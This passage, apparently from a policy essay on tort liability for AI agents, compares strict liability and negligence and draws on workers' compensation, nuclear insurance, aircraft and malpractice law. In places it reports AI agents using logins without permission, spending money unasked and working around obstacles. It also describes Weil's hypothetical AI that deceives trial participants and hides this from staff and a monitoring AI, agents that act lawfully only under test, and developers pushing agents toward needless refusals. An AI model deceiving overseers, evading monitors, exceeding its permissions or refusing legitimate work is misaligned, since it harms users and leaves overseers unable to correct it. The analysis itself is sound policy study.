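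d × Δp × min(sH, A)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in brackets.

Take an agent with a 2 per cent chance of causing a $100 million loss, and a $1 million safeguard that would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $1.5 million, so it is worth having. But if the developer bears 30 per cent of the loss and victims win half the time, it saves only $225,000 and declines. Other values give these results, assuming the developer can pay:

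| Developer's share of the loss | Chance of a successful claim | Developer's saving | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $1.5 million | Yes |
| 100% | 50% | $750,000 | No |
| 30% | 100% | $450,000 | No |
| 30% | 50% | $225,000 | No |

The developer buys the safeguard only if s × d is more than two-thirds, where s is the share of the loss it bears and d is the share of victims who win in court. Raising only one of them is not enough here. Even if a legislature made the developer bear the whole loss, the developer would not buy the safeguard while half the victims lost in court. The European Union's rules on disclosure and presumptions raise d, but they would not change the developer's decision if it still bore only 30 per cent of the loss.

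Real developers also worry about their reputations and customers, so they will sometimes buy safeguards that the formula doesn't justify. They are more likely to do this when an accident would make the news than when a supplier would quietly lose some records.

### Losses larger than the company

Assets matter because people can't lose more than they have, as the economist Steven Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, since it can lose only the $100 million.

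An AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose it has $10 billion, its model could cause a $100 billion catastrophe, and a $50 million safeguard would make that less likely by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $100 million. Even if the developer is liable for all the harm and victims always win, the safeguard reduces the developer's own expected loss by only $10 million. The developer would need more than $50 billion in assets before the safeguard paid for itself.

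Developers can have even less reason to build safeguards that limit the damage. An emergency shutdown system might reduce the same catastrophe from $100 billion to $20 billion. That would spare the victims $80 billion, but the developer would gain nothing because it would go bankrupt either way. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) analyses the two kinds of precaution separately because limited assets affect them differently. It also distinguishes companies that cannot pay from companies that victims never manage to sue. In the formula, a low d reduces the value of every safeguard in proportion, while a low A has no effect until the developer's share of the loss exceeds it.

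Small companies reach that point much sooner. A start-up with $5 million would save at most $75,000 by buying the $1 million safeguard against the original $100 million accident. Strict liability would therefore put the least pressure on the companies with the fewest assets, and a large developer might pay one of them to do its riskiest work. Shavell (2005) notes that judgment-proof parties take too little care and also take up harmful activities too often. Requiring insurance or a minimum level of assets would keep some of them out of those activities.

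### Precautions that a court can check

Under negligence, the developer pays only if it left out a precaution that a court thinks it should have taken. Suppose courts check for the $1 million safeguard and hold a developer without it liable for the whole loss. A developer that leaves it out faces an expected liability of $2 million, from a 2 per cent chance of a $100 million loss. Buying the safeguard costs $1 million and ends that liability, so the developer buys it. Victims bear the remaining expected loss of $500,000.

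If the developer bore the whole loss under strict liability, it would also buy the safeguard, but it would gain less by doing so. Its expected costs would fall from $2 million to $1.5 million, because it would still pay for the remaining accidents. Shavell argues that negligence therefore works better for judgment-proof companies. Suppose the $50 million safeguard reduces the chance of the $100 billion catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer with $10 billion would reduce its expected liability by only $10 million, so it would not buy the safeguard. Under negligence, it would buy the safeguard, because without it the developer would face the full 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million.

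Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan object that this ignores causation. A careless company can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the catastrophe example, the safeguard would have prevented only one disaster in ten, so the developer would usually avoid liability, and the negligence rule would lose its advantage.

The need to prove causation can remove a developer's incentive to buy a safeguard, even one that works quite well. Suppose a safeguard would stop 40 per cent of an agent's accidents, but nobody can tell which ones. Claimants must show that the safeguard would more likely than not have prevented their accident. None of them can, so they all lose, and the developer has no reason to buy it. Herbosch proposes awarding damages for a lost chance, which would let each victim recover 40 per cent of their loss. On average, the developer would then pay for exactly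 the harm that the safeguard would have prevented.

### Precautions that nobody can check

A more basic weakness of negligence is that a court can require only precautions it can assess. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Nobody can establish this after a crash, so looking more often does not help a driver in a negligence case. Under strict liability, a driver who looks more often has fewer accidents and so pays less, even if the court cannot tell how often the driver looked.

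Much alignment research is hard for courts to evaluate. A court can easily tell whether an agent asks for confirmation before using a login. It would struggle to decide whether the developer should have spent another six months studying why its model works around obstacles, or tried a training method that no rival used. Suppose that work would have prevented $1.5 million of expected harm. If a court wouldn't find the developer negligent for skipping it, the developer saves nothing by doing it under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the harm however careful it was, so the same work saves it up to $1.5 million.

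Courts will be able to assess more precautions as researchers agree on good tests and training methods. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can expect a precaution before a whole industry has adopted it, but the precaution in that case was a working radio, which the tug owners could already buy. A claimant cannot point to an alignment technique that nobody has invented yet.

### How much to use an agent

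Under negligence, drivers don't pay for accidents that happen despite their care, so they may take trips even when the risk to pedestrians outweighs the pleasure of the trip. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, calls this the problem of activity levels, as distinct from levels of care. Strict liability makes drivers pay for these accidents too, so they have to consider the expected cost of each extra mile. For taxis, fares rise to cover accidents, so people take fewer rides.

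The same reasoning applies to the invoice agent, whose failures cost an average of $20 per run on the earlier estimate. A confirmation step that stopped nine in ten failures would reduce that to $2. Suppose some invoices are so simple that using the agent saves only $1 of a clerk's time. Under negligence, a firm that had added the confirmation step would have taken reasonable care and wouldn't be liable for the remaining failures. It would therefore use the agent on those invoices, gaining $1 while suppliers lost an average of $2. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for those losses, so it would give the invoices to the clerk.

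Liability helps third parties most, because customers who understand a risk can refuse the product or pay less for it. But customers often know only the average risk. In Shavell's example, diners know how common food poisoning is but not which kitchens are clean. Without liability, a restaurant that spent more on hygiene could not charge more for its meals, so restaurants would spend too little. A business is in the same position if it has read about agents deleting databases but cannot compare one model's risk with another's.

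Strict liability has a corresponding weakness because it gives victims less reason to protect themselves. A supplier that expects full compensation, for example, has less reason to delete its unused logins. Courts can reduce or refuse damages to careless victims, but Shavell proves that no rule based on how much care each side takes can also lead both sides to engage in the right amount of activity. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more. When an agent enters a stranger's computer system, the activity of the companies behind the agent surely matters more.

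### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make strict liability the main way of governing frontier AI, with regulation filling the gaps. Weil argues that regulators are good at enforcing established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for methods that no regulator has thought of. Strict liability would also spare courts the hard question of what counts as reasonable care.

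Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a stopgap until regulation arrives and worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Weil answers that if AI benefits people who don't pay for it, governments should subsidise those benefits directly with grants or prizes. Exempting developers from liability for the harm they cause is a badly targeted subsidy, because it is worth most to those whose models do the most damage.

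That is right in principle, but a legislature could easily pass the liability without the subsidies. Developers would then hold back some useful models, as Ramakrishnan fears. Some alignment research also needs a subsidy, because a developer that publishes a better training method makes its rivals' models safer too but gains nothing when those rivals pay less in damages. Weil accepts this and suggests public funding for safety research.

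Like the Future of Life Institute, Weil compares frontier AI with blasting, which is already subject to strict liability, in *Your AI Breaks It?*. But courts usually require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, thinks they are wrong to require that it be uncommon. The argument from activity levels supports Shavell, since people can do too much of a common activity as easily as a rare one. If courts keep the requirement, the outcome may depend on whether they describe the activity as training frontier models, which few companies do, or using them, which a great many businesses do.

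### Charging for catastrophes in advance

Strict liability alone would not make a developer with $10 billion take a risk of $100 billion in harm seriously. Weil proposes making the developer pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces some participants and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, which would be divided among the 100 injured participants, giving each another $20 million in punitive damages.

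Existing law is an obstacle to these punitive damages, which would be 200 times the compensation. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would satisfy the Constitution. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could make the necessary changes. A statute could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness, but it could not override a constitutional limit.

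The award in the example is also too small unless an accident like this was certain to happen. If the chance of a smaller accident leading to a successful claim was only one in ten, the developer could expect to pay $200 million on average for imposing a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but many developers could not pay $20 billion, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

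If the jury had estimated the catastrophic risk at 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the punitive damages would have been $200 million rather than $2 billion, and honest experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator, after seeing how the system failed. That is a fair point about timing, but a regulator can revise its estimate and apply it to every company, whereas a jury's estimate could bankrupt one developer without affecting a riskier rival.

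Weil also admits that the scheme would fail if developers expected few small accidents before a large one. Liability also would not cover every way a company could contribute to a disaster. If a company released an open model, and competitors learned from it and then cut corners to keep up, no judge would hold the first company liable for what the others built. For these reasons, and because companies may underestimate the danger, Weil would also require insurance that increased with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

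### Herbosch's changes to tort law

Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion about developers with a more conventional argument. Under this proposal, developers would be strictly liable for the harm their agents do, unless the harm results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice or the agent has large benefits for the wider public. Deployers would be liable in negligence, under a standard that becomes stricter the more they know about the agent. For example, a doctor with full information about a simple diagnostic tool would come close to strict liability for relying on it.

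Two changes in product liability would bring American law closer to this. Courts could treat inadequate training, including poor training data, as a manufacturing defect, which already carries strict liability. They could also apply the reasonable alternative design test more rigorously. Where a human could do the same job, Herbosch would let the claimant argue that the better design was to use no AI.

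The second change is more promising. Negligence law does not normally treat refraining from building or using an AI system as a precaution, so courts rarely ask whether an agent should have been doing a job at all. The second change would let a court consider whether the simple invoices should have been left to the clerk. The first change is harder to apply because it depends on the word "inadequate". A court can see that a developer used corrupted data or skipped a planned stage of training. But if the developer trained the model exactly as planned, the court would have to decide how much training was enough, and the claimant would be back to arguing about reasonable care.

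Herbosch presents these changes as refinements, and they do use familiar doctrines, but near-strict liability for developers would greatly change who pays. Herbosch mostly agrees with Weil on public benefits. Reducing a developer's liability would leave victims to bear the cost of progress, so Herbosch would rather spread it through insurance schemes or subsidies.

### Developer, deployer or user?

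A developer that pays for harm has a reason to improve the model, which protects everyone who deals with any copy of it. A deployer that pays has a reason to choose suitable tasks, limit the agent's permissions and buy a safer agent. If deployers can tell which agents are safer, they will pay more for them, which gives developers an indirect reason to build them. A user who pays will write clearer instructions and watch the agent more closely, but can do little else.

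*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, applies the principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. That will often be the developer, which controls the agent's design, training and safety rules. But for the invoice agent, it was probably the car-hire firm, which could have deleted an old login in a minute.

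American rules on shared fault could push more of the cost onto users. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without permission, after he had logged it into a grocery account. Haykel counts four states, plus the District of Columbia, that deny compensation to a claimant who was even 1 per cent to blame, and another 33 that deny it once the claimant's share reaches 50 or 51 per cent. In those 33 states, a user who lost $100,000 would recover $51,000 if 49 per cent at fault, but nothing if 51 per cent at fault. A developer therefore has a reason to fill its product with warnings and consent boxes that make the user look careless. Herbosch makes the same objection to rules that reward developers for stressing the deployer's negligence.

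Dividing liability equally among the companies weakens each one's reason to pay for safety. If the developer, the software company and the car-hire firm each paid a third of every loss, a company that bought the $1 million safeguard would save itself only $500,000, so none would buy it alone. They could agree to share the cost, but that is harder when a developer has thousands of customers. A better rule would let the victim recover the full loss from any of the companies, then divide the bill according to which of them had failed to take a worthwhile precaution. The company that left out the safeguard would then bear the full cost of that decision.

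### Agents designed to obey the law

Another approach is to design agents to obey the law, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. This would make part of alignment easier for courts to assess. A judge may not know how much research on a model's motives is enough, but can ask whether the developer trained and tested its agent not to enter other people's computers without permission. The law is also a more public standard than a company's own idea of good behaviour. But legality can be unclear, as the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows, and an agent could obey every law and still waste its user's money.

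Customers may not demand law-following agents. A business that profits from breaking the law would prefer an agent that helps it do so, and even an honest business may dislike an agent that keeps stopping to check. If deployers had to pay for their agents' illegal acts, a law-following agent would save them money, and developers would have a reason to build one.

Liability is a weaker incentive when the deployer is a government, because governments are immune from many lawsuits. Testing agents in advance therefore makes particular sense. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before giving agents government power, officials should verify that the agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

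It is not yet clear how anyone would verify that an agent follows the law, since it might behave lawfully in tests and differently once deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as only a first step. The idea of law-following AI has attracted people who otherwise favour adapting existing law, including Herbosch and Lior, who both co-wrote O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*.

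### Hidden tests and shifted risks

Testing can make a developer's legal position worse, because claimants can use the results to show the harm was foreseeable. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to test less or to keep the results vague. Courts try to prevent this by asking what a developer ought to have known, but it is hard to prove that someone should have found a risk nobody looked for. Weil's proposed punitive damages would make this problem worse, because an internal estimate of catastrophic risk could add billions of dollars to an award.

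Strict liability removes one reason for secrecy, since the developer pays whether or not it knew of the risk. But a developer with poor logs may still be harder to sue, because victims cannot prove what its model did. If that cut the developer's chance of having to pay from 50 to 25 per cent, it would halve both its expected bill and its financial incentive to buy safeguards. Herbosch would treat logging as part of reasonable care. Haykel suggests that courts should presume a developer liable if the claimant shows that its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice and that this caused the injury. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving it had reasonable safeguards. Under either rule, missing records would weaken the developer's case.

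Legislators could instead offer immunity in exchange for openness, as the RISE Act would, but a developer that pays none of the loss has less reason to fix the failures it discloses. A California bill, SB 813, would let private bodies certify developers and give certified developers a defence against some injury and property claims. Haykel warns that certifiers who need developers as clients may compete by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. A narrower protection would leave developers liable but stop claimants from using voluntary safety tests to prove fault. Developers would keep more of their incentive to fix problems, but claimants would lose some of their best evidence.

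Contracts can also weaken the incentive. A developer might require each deployer to reimburse it for any damages it pays to third parties. A deployer that understood the risk would insist on a lower price or a safer agent, so the developer would still have a reason to improve its model. But if the deployer underestimated the risk, it would pay full price and take on the loss as well, leaving the developer with less reason to improve. The AI LEAD Act's limit on such clauses would therefore matter most to small deployers, which can neither judge the risk nor bargain over it.

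### Too many refusals

Developers can also avoid liability by making agents refuse more requests. People seldom sue over a refusal, even one that costs them a lot.

Under negligence, uncertainty about what courts will decide can make developers too cautious. Suppose a developer has taken reasonable care by buying the $1 million safeguard, which leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of the $100 million accident. If courts wrongly find against careful developers one time in five, its expected liability is $100,000. The developer would then gain from adding a filter that persuaded every court it had been careful, even if the filter blocked thousands of legitimate requests, lost $60,000 in business and prevented no accidents. Shavell's survey concludes that such errors tend to produce excessive care, provided they are not too large.

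Under strict liability, looking careful to a court doesn't reduce what a developer owes, so a filter that prevented no accidents would waste money. But developers still have a reason to refuse useful requests when they can't charge for the benefits. Suppose an agent's help with medical research is worth $50 to future patients and carries an expected harm of $1, while the developer earns 10 cents. Allowing the request benefits society by $49 but costs the developer 90 cents. The developer could add a dollar to the price, but the researcher may not be willing to pay for benefits that go to other people.

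Competition limits needless refusals, because customers who meet them can switch to another agent. This protects useful work that customers will pay for, but it does much less for medical research whose main beneficiaries are not customers.

### Fixing only what people can see

Liability depends on someone noticing harm and tracing it to an agent. A developer can reduce that harm without making its model much better aligned. After the supplier's loss, for example, it could block the agent from using logins found in old files. This would help suppliers, but a model that still tends to work around obstacles may find another way.

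This is a serious problem for Weil's scheme, which uses small accidents as evidence of larger risks. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two measures. A software patch would prevent nine in ten small accidents but leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, while better training would halve both the number of small accidents and the risk of catastrophe. The patch would save the developer more in ordinary damages, and also in punitive damages, because courts would have fewer cases in which to award them. The developer would therefore choose the patch, and the public would face the same risk of catastrophe with fewer small accidents to warn of it.

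Weil acknowledged the danger in a discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the longer article that sets out Weil's scheme. Weil proposed awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This would stop courts from imposing huge awards for ordinary bugs, but a developer could still choose the patch, because an accident that never happens leads to no award. To reward the better training, someone would have to examine the model before it did any harm and tell whether its tendencies had changed or only its visible behaviour.

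## What does experience show about courts, statutes and safety?

Economic models of liability assume that courts decide cases soon enough to influence companies, and that companies respond by taking more care. Few courts have ruled on harm done by AI agents, so the evidence for these assumptions comes mostly from older risks, such as factory machines, nuclear reactors, aircraft and surgery.

### What federal judges have decided

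In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) studied 559 federal opinions and found that judges relied mainly on existing law. They searched a government database for opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning in the first ten pages, and found 727, dating from 2006 to April 2026. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute.

The team then sorted the rest by subject, by technology and by who was suing whom. GPT-5 did most of the sorting, using categories the researchers had developed by hand. Human readers checked 50 opinions and closely agreed with its sorting.

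| Subject of the dispute | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Use of AI in the litigation itself | 217 |
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection, including misleading investors | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, such as negligence | 38 |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

The conclusion about existing law is probably right, but the number 559 makes it look better supported than it is. The researchers did not count how often judges extended a doctrine or refused to. The largest group of opinions mostly concerns people who filed documents written by AI, which is not evidence about liability for an AI system's acts. Only 38 opinions concern harmful conduct, and some of those have little to do with AI agents. In one, the claimants blamed a railway for relying on AI to monitor its track instead of putting up fences.

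The sample also leaves out state courts, which hear most negligence and product claims, and cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion.

Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with a public database of AI incidents and found that about 26 per cent of the incidents involved failures or limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. They think victims sue over whatever existing law recognises, which may not be what harmed them most. Other claims fail before a judge considers the harm, because the claimant agreed to arbitration or a statute protects the defendant. The supplier in the invented case never signed an arbitration clause with the developer, but the rule against recovering purely financial loss could end its case just as early.

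### Are courts too slow?

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright in December 2023. *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was nowhere near a decision. Meanwhile, businesses across the country came to depend on the technology in dispute. Wilf-Townsend argues that this delay affects the result, because judges with room to decide either way will avoid a ruling that could cripple an industry. Only one copyright ruling has cost an AI company a great deal. It led to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, but it concerned pirated books and did not restrict training itself.

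This argument is strongest for rules that would apply to every developer at once. A judge who made all developers strictly liable might endanger the industry, while a ruling that one software company was careless for omitting a confirmation step would not. That risk is another reason to expect strict liability to come from a legislature, if it comes at all.

Settlements slow the law down further. Fortune (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the *Garcia* case and several others without disclosing terms or admitting liability. Calvert (2026) notes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that this left undecided whether a chatbot is a product, how to prove that it caused a suicide, and whether the First Amendment protects its words. If the First Amendment does protect them, most negligence claims over chatbots' words would probably fail.

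Lena Kempe, a lawyer who advises technology companies, is more impressed by the courts. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), she calls the early ruling in *Garcia* a "game-changer" that should lead companies to test their products and record the results. Companies can learn from a preliminary ruling that a lawsuit may be long and expensive. But news of a settlement came within days of Kempe's article, and the settlement means that no appeal court will decide whether the ruling was correct.

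Other courts will have a chance to rule. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). But states also settle cases, as they did with Meta in August, so these suits could end without a ruling.

Legislatures are also slow. According to *AI Regulation Report* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), American state legislators introduced 1,080 AI bills in 2025 and did not enact most of them. European legislators took until 2024 to settle whether their 1985 product liability rules covered software. But once passed, a statute gives every company an answer on the same date, including companies that nobody has sued. A trial court's ruling binds only the parties, and by the time an appeal court considered the invoice agent, its developer might have replaced the model several times.

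### Workers' compensation

Around 1900, an injured American worker had to prove that the employer had been negligent. The worker usually lost if a fellow employee had caused the accident, if the worker had been partly at fault, or if the court thought the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job. Only about half the families of workers killed on the job received anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

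Employers also had reason to dislike the system. Over the next decade, accidents became more common, legislatures passed new liability laws and courts narrowed employers' defences, so employers could no longer predict what they would owe (Fishback and Kantor, 1996, *The Adoption of Workers' Compensation in the United States 1900-1930*). Employers, workers and insurers all came to expect to gain from a change. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced negligence suits with workers' compensation.

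Under the new workers' compensation laws, employers paid set benefits for any accident arising from the job, whoever was at fault. In return, workers gave up the right to sue for negligence (Fishback and Kantor, 2000, *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*). Families of accident victims received 1.5 to 3 times as much as before, although employers recovered some of the cost by paying lower wages.

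Workers' compensation had mixed effects on safety. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that fatal accidents fell in manufacturing but rose in coal mining. The usual explanation is that factory owners could save money on claims by putting guards on machines. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms where a foreman might visit once a day, so mine owners often found it cheaper to pay claims than to prevent accidents. Because miners earned more by digging more coal, better benefits may also have made them more willing to take risks. Researchers have to infer these effects by comparing states that changed their laws at different times, while machines and safety rules were also changing.

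This supports putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A deployer that cannot watch its agent is somewhat like the mine owner, except that it can restrict the agent's access in advance.

Only a legislature could have made this bargain, because it required a schedule of benefits, a way of securing payment and an end to most suits against employers. New York's highest court struck down the state's first compulsory law in 1911, and the state had to amend its constitution before trying again. States still run these programmes, though they had to extend many of the early laws, which covered accidents but not diseases that develop slowly. A statute that listed the harms AI agents can cause would probably have similar gaps.

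The bargain would be hard to copy for the supplier. An employer and a worker already have a contract, and the worker's wage gives a measure of the loss. The supplier has no contract with the software company, and there is no obvious formula for the value of deleted records.

### Nuclear accidents

Congress wrote liability rules for nuclear power before any commercial reactor had a serious accident. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave them insurance, government backing and a limit on what they could owe.

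The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current US rules on liability for nuclear accidents. Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible surcharge of 5 per cent. The industry owes nothing beyond the resulting total of about $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims.

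The scheme has compensated people quickly. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced money for living expenses to families who had left their homes. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

Owners must also give up most of their legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", but the regulator decided that the Three Mile Island accident was not one. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts similar disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" if governments copy nuclear insurance for AI.

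Price-Anderson weakens owners' financial reason to prevent accidents. Suppose one reactor did $10 billion of damage. Insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of all 95 reactors would split the other $9.5 billion equally. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay $100 million for it, or 1 per cent of the harm. Owners still have some financial reason to be careful, because an accident can destroy an expensive reactor and insurers set premiums according to the risk at each site. But most of the outside pressure for safety comes from a regulator that licenses and inspects every plant. A legislature that copied the insurance pool for AI without the inspectors would leave out much of that pressure.

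The limit on liability is harder to defend today than the insurance. Congress first approved the scheme for ten years, then kept extending it, most recently to the end of 2065. Critics call the limit a subsidy because owners don't have to pay the full cost of a disaster. The Congressional Research Service notes that damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster have exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would be limited to $47.8 billion.

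Only Congress could have made competing electricity companies pay for one another's reactor accidents, and a fund for AI catastrophes would need a statute for the same reason. The case for capping AI developers' liability is much weaker, because they have already built frontier models without a cap, whereas electricity companies would not build reactors without one.

### Damage on the ground from aircraft

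Early aeroplanes crashed often, and people on the ground could do little to protect themselves. In 1922 the commission that drafts model laws for the states proposed making aircraft owners strictly liable for damage on the ground. Twenty-three states adopted the proposal, but only 18 still held owners strictly liable by 1945, and only six by 1987.

Washington's Supreme Court considered the question that year in *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*. A plane had run out of fuel and landed on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage in Seattle, causing $3,199.89 in damage. Justice Callow, writing for the majority, declined to impose strict liability because flying had become common and valuable, and careful operation under extensive federal regulation could make it safe enough. Crosby would have to prove negligence, though a court might infer it from the crash.

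The dissenting judges considered this a policy choice, and objected to making Crosby prove fault to recover such a small sum. Their objection was reasonable, because an expert who could explain why the engine stopped might well charge more than $3,199.89. Someone who lost a few thousand dollars to an AI agent would have the same difficulty.

The law professor Anat Lior expects AI to follow a similar path, telling Insurance Business that strict liability makes sense while the technology is new and that negligence will suit it better once there are enough safety mechanisms. The history of aircraft supports this, but by the time most states had returned to negligence, federal officials were certifying aircraft and licensing pilots. Nobody certifies invoice agents, so wide use alone would be a poor reason to relax strict liability for them.

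The aircraft statutes also show that a rule can outlast the conditions that justified it. Once flying became safer, each legislature had to repeal or amend its own law, and some took decades. A legislature worried about this could give strict liability for AI an expiry date.

Wisconsin's compromise, a statute reproduced in FindLaw's *Damages by aircraft or spacecraft*, requires the owner or pilot of an aircraft or spacecraft to prove that the damage was not due to negligence. A similar rule would suit AI agents well, because a company with good logs could show that it had been careful, and one without them would probably lose.

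### Malpractice law and patient safety

The best modern evidence on whether liability makes people careful comes from medicine. Many American states have, at different times, capped the damages patients can recover for pain and suffering. Researchers compare how patients' outcomes changed after a cap with how they changed over the same years in states that did not change their laws. If the threat of lawsuits makes doctors careful, injuries should rise where states introduce caps.

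Researchers have mostly not found that a greater risk of being sued makes medical care safer. In a 2020 *JAMA* paper, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no link between deaths and the risk of being sued, and the other five found only limited evidence of one.

More recently, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) reached a different conclusion. They studied five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005, using hospital records of largely preventable mistakes and complications, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery. Safety generally got worse in those states compared with states that had no new caps. Earlier researchers could plausibly have missed effects like these because they looked at deaths, and most patients who die would have died even with safer care.

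Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) compared patients who could sue over negligent care with patients who could not. Active-duty members of the American armed forces could not sue over care in military hospitals, but their families could, as could service members treated in civilian hospitals. To separate the effect of immunity from patients' own choices, Frakes and Gruber used the closure of military hospitals, which pushed patients into civilian ones. Immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits does not protect patients. Military doctors still answer to their superiors, however, so the result does not show what immunity would do if lawsuits were the only check on doctors.

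Who pays damages may affect safety as much as the amount does. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) examined American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that caps on damages for pain and suffering led to more complications in labour. Complications fell when states changed the rule that let a patient collect the whole award from any one defendant, typically the hospital. Doctors who could no longer leave the hospital to pay had more reason to be careful. For AI agents, this supports dividing the final bill according to who skipped a precaution.

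Malpractice law might have weak effects because, in the economists' formula, extra care would save a doctor almost nothing. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, Harvard researchers found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. When patients do claim, insurance pays most of what doctors owe, and premiums often depend more on a doctor's specialty than on their own record.

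### Medical devices and implants

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, compared patents for medical devices in states that limited malpractice damages with patents elsewhere. Patenting fell by roughly 15 per cent after the limits, and fell most in the fields of medicine where patients sued most. The likely explanation is that doctors are less interested in equipment that makes treatment safer when they are less afraid of lawsuits. The number of patents of the very highest quality did not change, so the lost inventions were probably useful but not revolutionary.

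Their later paper, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that liability had the opposite effect. Vitek made jaw implants coated with Teflon, which broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. Suits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears. DuPont successfully defended itself but spent far more doing so than it had earned from the material, and it and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Implant patenting fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting suppliers of such materials from most suits.

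The two results are compatible. Doctors can't easily stop treating patients, so liability gave them a reason to buy safer tools, whereas DuPont earned very little from implants and could leave the market. Both papers measure patents, however, not whether patients were better off. Fewer new implants might have been a benefit if the ones never developed would have been like Vitek's.

### Does this evidence apply to AI developers?

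No published study appears to measure how liability changes what AI developers do. Researchers have had little to measure, since California's AB 316 took effect only in January 2026 and no American court has yet found an AI agent defective. Comparing states with different laws, as researchers have done for hospitals, will also work badly for AI. A hospital responds to the law of its own state, but a developer usually sells the same model in every state, so a strict law in one state could change the model everywhere and leave nothing to compare it with. Comparing the European and American versions of an agent may be more informative once the EU's new product liability rules apply, unless developers release the same agent in both places.

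Developers would probably respond more strongly to a lawsuit they expected to lose than the evidence about doctors suggests, because one fix improves every copy of a model and insurance would cover less of what the largest developers owed. But malpractice claims are rare, and claims over harm by AI agents may be too, because many victims may never learn that an agent harmed them, let alone whose it was.

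Device makers are a closer comparison to AI developers, since both design products that other people use. The history of implants suggests that developers facing strict liability would keep selling agents for profitable work such as coding, but might withdraw from small, risky markets such as software for rare diseases. A developer could leave such a market by changing its terms of use, leaving the hospitals and start-ups that had built on its model to look for another supplier.
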